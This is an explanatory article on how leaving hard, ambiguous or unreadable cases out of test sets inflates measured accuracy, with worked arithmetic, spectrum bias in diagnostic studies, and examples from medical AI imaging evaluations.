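# How excluding hard and ambiguous cases from test sets inflates measured AI reliability

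## How leaving out test cases changes a score

A test set is a collection of cases with known answers. To test a system such as a blood test, a program that reads X-rays or a language model, developers run it on these cases, count how often its output matches the known answer, and publish the result as a score. Doctors, customers and regulators tend to read the score as the system's reliability, the share of cases it will get right in ordinary use.

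A test score reflects a system's reliability in ordinary use only if the test set resembles that use. Often it doesn't, because the people who build test sets first remove cases such as blurred photographs, scans on which two specialists disagreed, and exam questions with wrong answers in the key. Some of these removals are justified, but others take out cases the system would have failed, which makes the published score too high. The size of the error can mostly be worked out with arithmetic, which is the same for heart scans as for coding tasks.

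### What builders remove

A *test item* is a case plus the label or check used to decide whether an answer is right. Test builders leave out three kinds of material. An *ambiguous case* is a real input on which competent judges disagree, or which has no single right answer. An *unreadable case* is a real input too poor in quality to judge, such as a scan that blurred because the patient moved. Medical papers call these cases "ungradable" or "non-evaluable". A *faulty item* has a wrong label or a broken check, or lacks information that a real user would have supplied.

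The most important distinction is between faulty items, such as those with a wrong answer key, and the rest. A system in use will encounter borderline shadows on patients' lungs and bad photographs, but wrong answer keys occur only in the test.

Medical statisticians also distinguish uninterpretable test results from borderline ones. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) reviewed 110 articles on how to handle such results. An "uninterpretable" result carries no information about the disease. An "intermediate" result is a valid reading that falls between clearly positive and clearly negative, and the person may be in transition from healthy to ill. A study that drops intermediate results keeps only people whose results are clearly positive or clearly negative, which can by itself raise its accuracy figures. Uninterpretable results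 are more like missing ones, but excluding them can also bias the figures, because whatever spoiled the test may be associated with the disease.

### Where the removal happens

Cases can disappear at four points: sampling, quality screening, labelling and scoring.

Removing cases at the sampling stage is the hardest kind of exclusion to detect, because there is usually no record of how many were removed. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, compare studies of ultrasound for blood clots in the leg. In one study, which recruited every eligible patient in turn, emergency doctors found 70% of the clots and correctly cleared 89% of the patients without one. Studies that selected patients less strictly reported finding 100% of the clots and correctly clearing 92 to 100% of the patients without one. Pavlou and colleagues suggest that those studies may have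 left out complex patients, patients who were difficult to scan, or ambiguous results. Other differences between the studies may also have contributed to the gap.

Quality screening removes cases after the data are collected. The *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, a reporting standard for research on root-canal disease, reproduce a protocol by Virdee and colleagues, who took each sample with three cones and abandoned the whole sample if heavy bleeding contaminated any of them. This is a sensible laboratory rule, but it can distort the result if bleeding is associated with the disease.

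A test builder can drop cases during labelling by asking several people for an answer to each item and keeping only the items on which they agree. An analyst can also drop cases during scoring, after the test has run, by leaving inconclusive results out of the calculation. Readers often cannot tell that inconclusive results were left out. Stahlmann and colleagues cite a finding that only a third of the diagnostic studies in systematic reviews from 2005 to 2011 adequately reported their inconclusive results and how they handled them.

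Sometimes the system itself excludes cases. An abstaining classifier is a program that may decline to answer. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) distinguishes the classifier's score on the cases it answered from the score it would have had if it had answered them all. The second score is lower if the classifier abstains on the cases it is more likely to get wrong.

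Abstention need not make a score misleading. If a clinic sends every patient with a middling result for a second test, it needs to know how accurate the first test is outside that middle range. But the study should exclude cases by the same rule that is used in practice, and the score should be published with the share of cases it does not cover.

### The measures

*Accuracy* is the share of test items on which the AI's output matches the *reference label*, the answer that the test's builder treats as correct. The reference label is often the majority vote of several annotators. An item's *agreement rate* is the share of annotators who chose the majority label, so four votes out of five give a rate of 0.8.

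Medicine splits accuracy into two measures. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases that test positive, and *specificity* is the share of healthy cases that test negative. For the many systems that output a number instead of a yes or no, researchers often report the *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that the system scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

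### The formula

Call the share of eligible cases that the builder left out the exclusion rate, *e*. Call the score on the kept cases *K* and the score on the excluded cases *X*. The score on all eligible cases, the full-set score, is the weighted average of the two:

full-set score = (1 − *e*) × *K* + *e* × *X*

The overestimate is the kept-set score minus the full-set score. Subtract, and most of the terms cancel:

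overestimate = *K* − (1 − *e*) × *K* − *e* × *X* = *e* × (*K* − *X*)

The overestimate equals the share of cases excluded times the difference in score between the kept and the excluded cases. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for people who do not answer. *Role of survey response rates on valid inference* (Marino and Pagano, 2018) applies a framework from the statistician Cochran to HIV surveys in Africa. In these surveys, the error in the estimated infection rate is the share of people without a test result times the difference in infection rate between them and the people who took the test.

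Suppose the builder of a test set excludes 200 of 1,000 inputs. The system is right on 95% of the remaining cases and, when the excluded ones are checked later, on 65% of those.

| | Inputs | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 800 | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| Excluded | 200 | 130 | 70 | 65% |
| All | 1,000 | 890 | 110 | 89% |

If a test set leaves out 20% of cases, and a system scores 95% on the kept cases and 65% on the excluded ones, the overestimate is 0.20 × (95 − 65), or 6 points. The overestimate is large only when both the share of excluded cases and the gap in accuracy are large. Excluding 1% of cases changes the score by at most one point, however hard they are, and excluding 40% doesn't change it if those cases are no harder for the system than the rest. Exclusion can also lower the score, because cases that people find hard may be easy for a machine.

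The formula applies separately to diseased patients for sensitivity and to healthy patients for specificity, so a low overall exclusion rate can hide a high one in the smaller group. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease and the study excludes 50 patients, 30 of them diseased. The paper will report an exclusion rate of 5%, but the formula for sensitivity uses the rate among diseased patients, which is 30%.

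### Why errors matter more than accuracy

The six-point difference in the example means that the failure rate more than doubles, from 5% on the kept cases to 11% on all cases. A hospital that planned for 50 mistakes in every thousand cases gets 110, and 70 of those fall in the 200 cases that the published score left out.

An overestimate of a given size misses a larger share of the errors when the score on the kept cases is higher. If that score is 70%, a 6-point overestimate means 36 errors per hundred cases where the user expected 30. If it is 99%, the same overestimate means 7 errors where the user expected 1.

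Small differences in error rate also compound when a system has to get many steps right in a row. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from a simple model in which a language model succeeds at each step with probability *p* and a single mistake ruins the task. It then completes *t* steps with probability *p* to the power *t*, and its success rate falls to *s* after about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. With 95% accuracy per step, the chance of finishing drops below one half at the fourteenth step, and with 89% it does so at the sixth. The model assumes that steps are independent and equally hard and that the system never repairs its mistakes. Not all of these assumptions held in the paper's experiments. Accuracy per step fell as the tasks went on, and models made more errors when their earlier output contained errors, though models that reason at length before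 answering escaped that second effect.

Even accuracy on the full set measures only part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists four components for AI agents: consistency, robustness to small changes, predictability of failure and limits on how bad a failure can be. An average success rate cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. If the 11% of errors cluster in blurred images, a clinic can route those images to a person, but if the builder removed them from the test set, the results won't show that the clinic should.

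### When nobody has scored the excluded cases

Usually *X* is unknown because the builder threw the cases away or never labelled them. The full-set score must then lie between 76%, if the system would have failed on all 200 excluded inputs (760 right out of 1,000), and 96%, if it would have succeeded on all of them (960 right). The range is 20 points wide, which is the exclusion rate.

Manski (2026) derives the general version for any survey or experiment with missing outcomes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. A larger sample does not narrow the range, because it adds missing cases along with observed ones. Only better data or a further assumption can narrow it.

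A system that scores 95% with a fifth of the cases excluded could score as much as 19 points lower on the full set but at most 1 point higher, because a high score leaves little room above it. This range is often wide enough to change which of two systems ranks higher. A rival that scores 93% on the same kept cases would come out ahead on the full set if it beat the first system by more than 8 points on the excluded cases.

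Leaving out cases affects AUC more, because AUC compares each positive case with each negative one. If a builder drops 20% of the positive cases and 20% of the negative ones, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the pairs remain. The missing 36% could all be ranked correctly or all incorrectly, so the range for the full-set AUC is 36 points wide.

Medical researchers call the two extremes the worst-case and best-case scenarios, and the dental guidelines describe both. In the worst case, every missing result in a diseased patient counts as a missed disease and every missing result in a healthy patient counts as a false alarm. Juljugin, Stahlmann and Zapf (2026), in *Comparison of methods to handle missing values in a binary index test*, find that this gives a useful lower bound but a badly biased estimate. Reporting the range between the extremes has never been popular. Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed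 a similar calculation in 1954, and Manski recounts that Cochran later played it down because the resulting error figures were too large to be useful. One could reply that a wide range accurately describes how little anybody knows. Marino and Pagano recomputed the ratio of female to male HIV infection in 27 surveys, setting all missing tests first to negative and then to positive. In 20 surveys the range included equal infection rates, although most of the published figures showed more infection among women.

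If the excluded cases still exist, scoring a small random sample of them narrows the range of possible full-set scores. Suppose a builder checks 50 of the 200 and finds 65% right. The sampling error on that figure is roughly 13 points either way, but the excluded cases are only a fifth of the full set, so the range for the full-set score shrinks from 20 points to about 5.

### When exclusion does no harm

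Researchers who cannot go back to the excluded cases usually assume that these cases are *missing at random*. This means that among cases with the same true condition and other recorded facts, whether a case was excluded is unrelated to whether the system would have been right on it.

Excluding cases does the least harm when they are lost by accident. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* (Ma, Suri and Chu, 2014) gives the example of a urine sample contaminated by mistake. Such accidents are as likely to affect easy cases as hard ones, so *K* equals *X* apart from chance, and exclusion only reduces the sample size.

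Exclusion rates can also differ between sick and healthy people without biasing every measure. Suppose that healthy people give unreadable results twice as often as sick people, but that within each group the unreadable cases are no harder than the others. Sensitivity and specificity stay correct, because sensitivity is calculated only from the sick and specificity only from the healthy. But the test set loses a larger share of its healthy people, so the disease looks more common than it is. When Ma and colleagues simulated this with 20% of healthy and 10% of diseased results missing, the estimated share of diseased people was almost 10% too high in relative terms. This error also biases the predictive values, the chances that a positive result means disease and that a negative one means health, which doctors tend to care about more than sensitivity and specificity.

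Deleting cases with missing results can give wrong answers even when the data are missing at random. This happens, for example, if old patients drop out more often and the test also behaves differently in them. The analyst then has to use the recorded ages to correct for the loss. Juljugin and colleagues compared seven methods across 729 simulated scenarios. Under this kind of missingness, deletion gave sensitivities that were too low and specificities that were too high. Multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with values that the recorded facts make plausible, was nearly unbiased. When the chance of dropping out depended on the missing result itself, all seven methods failed.

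That last situation is worrying for test sets because builders exclude cases for being ambiguous, and ambiguity is a likely cause of error for the system too. Manski considers the assumption rarely credible for observational data. It is doubtful in the HIV surveys, for example, because people who suspect that they carry the virus have a reason to refuse the test. Stahlmann and colleagues stress that researchers cannot check the assumption from the data, because the data don't include the reason for a gap. Statisticians have disagreed about the assumption in the case of unreadable heart scans.

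For a program that abstains, missing at random holds almost automatically on fresh test data, because the program has no access to the right answer when it abstains. But Choe and colleagues add that an evaluator can estimate its accuracy on the inputs it skipped only if it sometimes answers on every type of input. If it always abstains on a certain type, its accuracy there could be anything. Excluding every photograph below some sharpness causes the same problem, since no statistical method can estimate accuracy on the excluded photographs from results on the sharper ones.

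### When removal corrects the score

Removing faulty questions, by contrast, makes the score more accurate. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and a model answers 96% of both the sound and the faulty questions correctly. It scores 912 on the 950 sound questions. It also answers 48 of the 50 faulty ones correctly, but those answers are marked wrong under the key, so its total score is about 91%. Deleting the faulty questions raises the score to 96%, the model's true accuracy. The formula would count this increase of about 5 points as an overestimate, which would be a mistake because users won't encounter wrong answer keys.

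Wrong labels also limit how high a model can score by answering correctly. *TamilEOT* (2026), which presents a data set for detecting when a speaker on the telephone has finished, estimates that about 97.1% of its labels are right. The estimate comes from 197 clips and one listener, who turned out to be wrong on three. A model that scored well above 97.1% would have to be reproducing the labellers' mistakes. If a model does reproduce such mistakes, perhaps because it learned from labels with the same errors, deleting the faulty items lowers its score.

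Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, make the strongest case for cleaning test sets. When a few per cent of the labels are wrong, nobody can tell whether a model that misses a few per cent of the questions is making mistakes or being marked wrong unfairly. They revised items from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove label errors and ambiguity, and found that leading models still failed on elementary arithmetic word problems, which the noise had hidden.

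However, they set out to remove ambiguity along with the errors. The two are hard to separate, and the Tamil data show how badly a crude filter does it. The labels were right for 99.3% of clips where the two sources of evidence behind the label agreed, and for 93.5% where they conflicted. Wrong labels are therefore about nine times as common among the disputed clips, which make up 37.7% of the test set. Dropping the disputed clips would discard about 25 clips with wrong labels and about 350 with right ones out of every 1,000 in the test set.

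### The limit that disagreement sets

Even when no test items are faulty, a low score on ambiguous cases can reflect disagreement among experts as well as failures of the system. In *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate the score a competent expert could expect. Suppose three out of five doctors see a disease on a scan, so the reference label is "disease". A sixth doctor with the same training, judging independently, has a 60% chance of matching that label. Over many such scans, an expert's expected score equals the agreement rate, here 60%, and the chance of getting at least 80 out of 100 right is below 1 in 50,000. With an agreement rate of 90%, that chance is 99%.

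Calling in a senior doctor to break the tie does not remove the limit. Elangovan and colleagues treat the adjudicator's label as one more opinion, since another adjudicator might have chosen a different label. If each item has only one label, the agreement rate is unknown and can't be assumed to be 100%.

If experts agree fully on the 800 kept cases and split three to two on the 200 excluded ones, an expert would expect to score 100% on the kept set and 92% on the full set of 1,000 inputs. Excluding the disputed cases therefore raises the expert's score by 8 points with no change in skill. The system's 65% on those cases is slightly better than the 60% an expert would expect. Random guessing would be expected to score 50%, so these cases do little to distinguish good systems from bad ones, which is a real argument for excluding them. But the system's 95% on the kept set is still not a sound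 forecast of its performance, because disputed scans will still occur in practice, and on many of them its answer will differ from that of most doctors.

The agreement rate is not a ceiling for machines either. The result depends on the test-taker behaving like one more expert drawn from the same pool. A program that learned to predict the majority vote could in principle match the label every time, and Elangovan and colleagues cite simulations by Richie and colleagues in which models outscored people on labels with low agreement. They attribute small leads of this kind to chance, which is plausible for a small sample but less so for a large and steady lead.

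Some researchers recommend stratified reporting, which gives separate scores for items with high, middling and low agreement among labelers, along with the number of items in each band. When chest X-ray results are split this way, the measured differences between doctors and software change considerably. The method keeps every case in the test set, but it needs several independent labels per item, and experts' time is expensive.

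## Spectrum bias: tests tried on clear-cut patients

Medical researchers studied the effect of easy test cases long before software could read an X-ray. By the 1970s, many diagnostic tests had done well in their first studies and then proved useless to doctors. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) reviewed a series of such studies in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* and identified two faults. Some studies covered too narrow a range of patients, and in others the test reading and the final diagnosis were not independent.

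Ransohoff and Feinstein's two examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen test, which measures a protein that some tumours release into the blood, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, a dye test on white blood cells that doctors hoped would reveal bacterial infections. The researchers thought better study design might have prevented the early optimism about both tests.

*Spectrum bias* is an error in measured accuracy that arises when a test is tried on a narrow range of patients whose cases are easier than those met in use, or differ from them in some other way. The spectrum runs from advanced disease, through early and mild disease and other illnesses with the same symptoms, to perfect health. Tests usually do best at the two ends. Pavlou and colleagues note that some researchers prefer the name "spectrum effect", because an accuracy figure from a narrow group is correct for that group.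 The figure becomes wrong when a doctor applies it to other patients.

### How separate sampling removes the doubtful middle

Doctors order a test when they don't know whether a patient has the disease. A *consecutive* study copies that situation. Researchers recruit every patient who arrives with a certain complaint, give all of them the new test, and then use a more reliable method, such as surgery or long follow-up, to find out who has the disease.

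In a *case-control* study, researchers recruit people with a confirmed diagnosis (the cases) and, separately, people without the disease (the controls). Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2005), in *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies*, also call this a "two-gate design", because the two groups enter the study under different rules. The textbook chapter *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* points out that such studies never begin with people whose disease status is unknown, so they tend to include people whose status is clearer than it would be in a clinic.

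Comparing patients who have a confirmed disease with controls known to be free of it leaves out people who are hard to diagnose. Doctors can confirm advanced, typical disease more easily than early or unusual disease, so the cases are easy to detect and measured sensitivity rises. The controls are often healthy volunteers, who have neither the complaint that brings patients to the clinic nor the other illnesses that could cause a false positive, so measured specificity rises too. Patients whose diagnosis stayed uncertain fit neither group, so they drop out without a record.

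Suppose a clinic sees 100 patients with advanced disease and 100 with early disease, and a test detects 95 of the advanced cases and 65 of the early ones. Its sensitivity in the clinic is 80%. A study that takes its cases from a specialist ward, where everyone has advanced disease, will report 95%, which is 15 points too high. The formula for the overestimate gives the same result, because the study leaves out half the diseased patients and the detection rates of the two groups differ by 30 points.

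When a study uses healthy volunteers as controls, it excludes effectively 100% of the people without the disease whom a clinic would test. It therefore overestimates specificity by the full difference between specificity in the volunteers and specificity in those patients.

That gap can be large. *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe* (Leeflang, Ang and colleagues, 2016) reviewed blood tests for Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection. Specificity was around 95% in case-control studies with healthy controls, or about five false alarms per hundred uninfected people. It was around 80%, or about 20 false alarms per hundred, in cross-sectional studies, which recruit one group of people suspected of having the disease.

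If 100 of 1,000 patients have Lyme disease, a test with 77% sensitivity, the review's figure for Lyme disease of the nervous system, finds 77 of them. At 95% specificity, the test also gives 45 false positives, so 63% of its positive results are right. At 80% specificity, it gives 180 false positives, and only 30% of its positive results are right. Most of the patients who test positive would then get antibiotics for an infection they don't have, while their real illness went untreated.

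The use of healthy volunteers may not explain the whole difference, though. For the rash that marks early Lyme disease, Leeflang and colleagues found similar results in studies with healthy controls and studies whose controls had illnesses likely to cause false positives. Hand-picking sick controls evidently did not recreate the difficulty of a real clinic. The cross-sectional studies may also have differed in other ways, and none of the studies in the review had a low risk of bias in every respect.

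### The diagnostic odds ratio

To compare study designs across hundreds of different tests, researchers need a single number for each study. Most use the *diagnostic odds ratio*, the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds of a positive result in people without it. It can be calculated from sensitivity and specificity:

diagnostic odds ratio = sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity) × specificity / (1 − specificity)

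A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has an odds ratio of (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.8 / 0.2) = 16, compared with 1 for a useless test.

The *relative diagnostic odds ratio* measures how a design flaw changes a test's apparent accuracy. It is the diagnostic odds ratio in studies with the flaw divided by the ratio in studies of the same test without it. For example, a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 16. If the relative odds ratio is 3, a flawed study would report 48, which corresponds to sensitivity and specificity of about 87% each. This "threefold overestimate" therefore raises both by about 7 percentage points and lowers the reported error rate from 20% to about 13%.

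The inflation can affect sensitivity and specificity unequally. If sensitivity stays at 80%, tripling the odds ratio raises specificity from 80% to 92%. In the Lyme studies, specificity rose from 80% to 95%, which would multiply the odds ratio by 4.75 if sensitivity were unchanged.

### How large the effect is on average

Lijmer and colleagues (1999), as summarised by Pavlou and colleagues, examined 218 evaluations of diagnostic tests from 184 studies. Only 15 of the evaluations met all eight of their quality criteria. Case-control studies gave odds ratios three times as high as those from studies of an ordinary clinical population.

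A second analysis, from 2006, covered 487 studies in 31 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of earlier studies) and used none of the meta-analyses from the first. It examined several ways of choosing patients separately. The table applies the main results of both analyses to a test whose true sensitivity and specificity are 80%.

| How the study chose patients | Relative odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Apparent sensitivity and specificity |
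|---|---|---|
| Cases and separate controls (1999) | 3.0 (2.0 to 4.5) | 87% |
| Severe cases and healthy controls (2006) | 4.9 (0.6 to 37.3) | 90% |
| Not consecutively (2006) | 1.5 (1.0 to 2.1) | 83% |
| From existing records (2006) | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.2) | 83% |
| By referral for the test (2006) | 0.5 (0.3 to 0.9) | 74% |

The 4.9 estimate is the largest and the least reliable. Its confidence interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and it rests on five studies in two meta-analyses. One meta-analysis, of a laboratory test for a type of bacterial infection, showed severe overestimation. The other, of a questionnaire about alcohol abuse, showed a much smaller effect. The threefold estimate from 1999 is far better supported.

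In the 2006 result for non-consecutive patients, the 50% overestimate applies to the odds ratio and amounts to 3 percentage points for the test in the table. But Pavlou and colleagues cite it as a 50% overestimate of diagnostic accuracy.

The last row shows the effect in reverse. Patients whom a doctor refers for a test are often the doubtful ones, because doctors may treat the obviously ill without testing them and never send the obviously healthy. A study of referred patients therefore leaves out the easy cases at both ends of the spectrum, which makes the test look worse. Whether the lower figure is too low depends on where the test will be used, and it may be right for a hospital department that sees only referred patients.

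Studies can also lose their easy cases by accident. If the method that confirms the diagnosis is expensive or invasive, researchers may skip it for patients whose condition seems obvious. The remaining patients are then harder to diagnose than average, and the study underestimates the test's accuracy. This may be one reason analyses disagree about the effect of non-consecutive recruitment.

The 2006 analysis could not measure the effect of dropping uninterpretable results because fewer than half of the 487 studies reported them. Later research on heart scans has measured this effect.

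### Why there is no standard discount

A later analysis of 49 meta-analyses and 705 studies suggests that dividing every odds ratio from a case-control study by three would often be wrong. It estimated the effects on sensitivity and specificity separately, and found no statistically significant average effect of case-control design or of non-consecutive recruitment. The only significant effect came from confirming the diagnosis by different methods in different patients, which raised the odds ratio 1.8-fold. The effects of the other design features varied substantially between meta-analyses, so the average could hide large effects for some tests.

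Using separate control groups seems to have made little difference in studies of spinal tuberculosis. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of a rapid test that detects the DNA of the tuberculosis bacterium in *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*. When they removed the studies with separate control groups, sensitivity went from 77% to 80% and specificity from 100% to 99%. The odds ratio rose from 213 to 280, whereas removing spectrum bias should have lowered it, but the change means very little because the first figure is so uncertain (89 to 509).

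One plausible explanation is that patients with other spinal diseases are no more likely than healthy people to carry the bacterium's DNA. If a test almost never gives a false alarm in sick controls, using healthy ones cannot raise its specificity much. The reference label made a far bigger difference. When Ye and colleagues pooled the studies that used bacterial culture alone to decide who was infected, specificity was only 62%. Culture misses many real infections, so some of the test's correct positives count as false alarms.

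At the other extreme, Pavlou and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of MRI for detecting ruptured breast implants. Accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of women with symptoms than in studies of women without, so "accuracy" here must mean something like an odds ratio.

The odds ratio can also completely hide a change in patients. According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016), a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity but higher specificity where the disease is rare. If sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% and specificity rises from 80% to 87%, the odds ratio stays at about 16, although the test now misses 30% of patients with the disease instead of 20%.

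Knowing which patients are missing from a study often reveals whether it overestimates or underestimates a test's accuracy, even when the size of the error is unknown. So it seems too pessimistic to conclude, as some researchers have, that accuracy depends on too many characteristics to be predictable at all. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* mentions this view among the reactions to Ransohoff and Feinstein's work.

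### When researchers have good reasons to sample separately

Consecutive recruitment is impractical for rare diseases. If one child in a thousand has a certain kind of hearing loss, researchers must test about 100,000 children to find 100 with it. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues, in *Revisiting the place of diagnostic case-control studies*, say that very low prevalence forced them to use a case-control design to evaluate hearing tests for children starting school. Rutjes and colleagues also find such designs useful for early studies of a new test. There is little point in trying a test on harder cases if it cannot tell very ill people from healthy ones. For an overall evaluation, however, Rutjes and colleagues want case-control studies to resemble cross-sectional ones closely.

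*Recommendations for the development and use of imaging test sets* (Chalkidou, Shokraneh and colleagues, 2022) sets out principles for testing AI in British health screening. It recommends collecting images consecutively or at random. Where the disease is too rare for that, it suggests a hybrid design that includes everyone with the disease from a consecutive series and a random sample of everyone without it. Cases and controls then come from the same population. The test set is *enriched*, meaning it has an artificially high share of diseased people, but nobody has picked the clearest examples.

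Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, tested whether reweighting a sample of controls can reproduce the results from a full screening population. They used all the 2017 screening mammograms in a Swedish data collection: 867 examinations of women with cancer and 40,022 of women without. They ran three AI systems on the full set and compared the results with those for the same 867 cancer examinations plus 4,334 randomly chosen controls. With each control counted about nine times, the two sets gave statistically similar results on every accuracy measure.

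So enrichment does not have to inflate a score, but it can when cases and controls differ in something besides the disease. All three systems did better on images from Philips machines than on those from GE machines. When Schurz and colleagues combined Philips images of cancers with GE images of healthy women, the AUC rose, and with the opposite pairing it fell. Combining images of cancers in women over 55 with images of healthy women of 55 or younger also inflated the AUC for two of the three systems.

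*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), a review of ways to use AI in screening programmes, excluded data sets enriched to more than 10% cancers unless the researchers had reweighted the results to match the population. This rule is reasonable, but reweighting corrects only the proportions. If the healthy women in the set were unusually easy to classify, the reweighted results will still overstate how well the AI classifies healthy women.

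### Selection problems in studies of AI imaging

Developers of medical AI often start from collections of images with confirmed diagnoses, which makes case-control designs convenient. Pavlou and colleagues cite a warning that these designs force patients into two distinct groups, diseased and healthy. Real patients may have a condition that resembles the disease, or several illnesses at once.

Jayakumar, Sounderajah and colleagues (2022), in *Quality assessment standards in artificial intelligence diagnostic accuracy systematic reviews*, collected the ratings that reviewers had given to AI studies on QUADAS-2, a standard checklist for bias in diagnostic research. Of 423 studies, 243 (57.5%) had a high or unclear risk of bias in patient selection, the worst result among the checklist's four areas. Many of these ratings were unclear rather than high. Among 115 studies of CT and MRI scans, for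 example, reviewers rated 14% as high risk and 47% as unclear. An unclear rating means that readers cannot tell whether a study chose easy patients.

McGenity, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, found the same problem among 100 studies of AI that diagnoses disease from microscope slides. Sensitivity averaged 96.3% and specificity 93.3%, but 99 of the studies had a high or unclear risk of bias, or doubtful relevance to practice, in at least one area. Details of how the researchers selected their cases were often ambiguous or missing.

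AI systems can still score highly when tested on consecutive cases. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies* (2026), researchers in Wales ran an AI system on 982 consecutive cases and removed 134 that turned out not to contain stomach tissue. Excluding them was fair for a system meant for stomach biopsies, provided that somebody also removes such samples in practice. On the remaining 848 cases, sensitivity was 98.5% and specificity was 94.7%, slightly above the averages in the pathology review.

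### The same system on selected and routine images

The most direct evidence comes from running one system on both kinds of test set. In *AI-Based CXR First Reading*, Vasilev, Vladzymyrskyy and colleagues (2023) did this in Moscow with a commercial chest X-ray program from the South Korean company Lunit.

The researchers first built a set of 73 X-rays. They left out images if two experienced radiologists disagreed on whether they showed one of the listed abnormalities, as well as images with technical defects and patients who had had lung surgery. They then ran the program on 5,373 consecutive X-rays from the city's hospitals and clinics. They dropped 621 of these for defects such as a side view or a rotated patient, which left 4,752.

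| | 73 selected X-rays | 4,752 routine X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 77% |
| Specificity | 89% | 81% |
| Diagnostic odds ratio (calculated from the two rows above) | about 73 | about 14 |

The odds ratio on the selected images is about five times the one on routine images, a larger gap than the threefold average for case-control studies. The missing cases may not explain all of this gap, because the first AUC was measured on only 73 images and could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.87 and 1.00. The real difference in AUC may therefore be much smaller than 10 points.

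The labels also came from different sources. Several readers had agreed on the labels for the selected images, while a text-analysis program labeled each routine image normal or abnormal based on a single radiologist's report. Radiologists often leave small or harmless changes out of their reports. Of 153 false alarms that experts confirmed, 139 involved findings such as slight scarring or an enlarged heart that the original report had not mentioned. The image-reading program may have detected something real that the radiologist considered unimportant. A set of clear examples lacks these borderline findings, but part of the program's measured error on them is a disagreement about what counts as abnormal.

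The selected X-rays were also older, dating from 2018 and 2019, while the routine ones came from late 2020, when Covid-19 was filling hospitals. The program had no category for viral pneumonia. Even the routine score omits the 621 defective images, almost 12% of the total.

*Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists’ Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (2019) reports that a mammography system's AUC for detecting cancer was 0.895 on a group resembling ordinary screening patients and 0.850 on women who had had a biopsy. This comparison is cleaner because confirming a cancer takes a biopsy, so the cancers in the two groups should be largely the same. The women without cancer differ, since those in the biopsied group had looked suspicious enough for a doctor to take a tissue sample. When they are the only healthy cases, the chance that the system ranks a healthy case above a cancer rises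 from 10.5% to 15%.

Leaving out a small group of difficult patients can do harm even if the AUC barely changes. Schurz and colleagues removed women with the densest breasts, on whom all three systems performed worst. There were so few of these women that the AUC did not change significantly, but removing them shifted the distribution of scores and so changed the threshold above which a system flags a patient. When the researchers set the threshold without these women and then applied it to everyone, the systems flagged 27 to 35% more healthy women than with a properly set threshold, and found only 6 to 7% more cancers.

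### Other reasons why scores fall

Performance can also drop because fewer of the patients are ill, even if the cases are no harder. If a program has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and half the people in the test set are ill, 90% of its positive results are correct. If only 10 people in 1,000 are ill, the same program finds 9 of them and raises 99 false alarms, so only 8% of its positive results are correct. In *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection*, British researchers tested a program on consecutive patients sent by family doctors for a chest X-ray. Sensitivity and the number of false alarms per image were similar to earlier results on enriched test sets, but so few of the positive results were correct that the researchers judged the software unsuitable for these patients. The rarity of the disease can explain this without any spectrum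 bias.

The share of diseased cases can also change how human readers behave, which matters when a study compares them with AI. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists reread 758 mammograms from a screening programme, half of them showing cancer. Doctors in the original screening had detected 61% of these cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women. On the same images, the radiologists in the study detected 81% of the cancers but correctly cleared only 67% of the healthy women. Radiologists who see many cancers apparently become quicker to suspect the next one. A program with a fixed threshold does not adjust in this way, so a comparison on a test set with extra cancers can misstate the doctors' accuracy even if it measures the program's correctly.

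Performance drops further on new equipment and new populations. A systematic review cited in *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* found that 80% of algorithms did worse on images from outside the data used to develop them, and that 24% did worse by more than 10%. An algorithm can fail on an ordinary, clear image because an unfamiliar machine produced it, so these drops may not be due to easy test sets. When Schurz and colleagues set the alarm threshold on images from GE machines and applied it to images from Philips machines, false alarms rose by 63% for one system and by more than 400% for the other two.

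*Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues, 2026) lists spectrum bias and changes in equipment or population as separate risks. It notes that the World Health Organization recommends a short local trial on routine patients before a screening programme relies on such software. This trial shows how well the software works in one place, but not what caused any drop in performance. To measure the effect of exclusion alone, researchers would have to score the same system with and without the doubtful cases, using images from the same machines and labels made in the same way.

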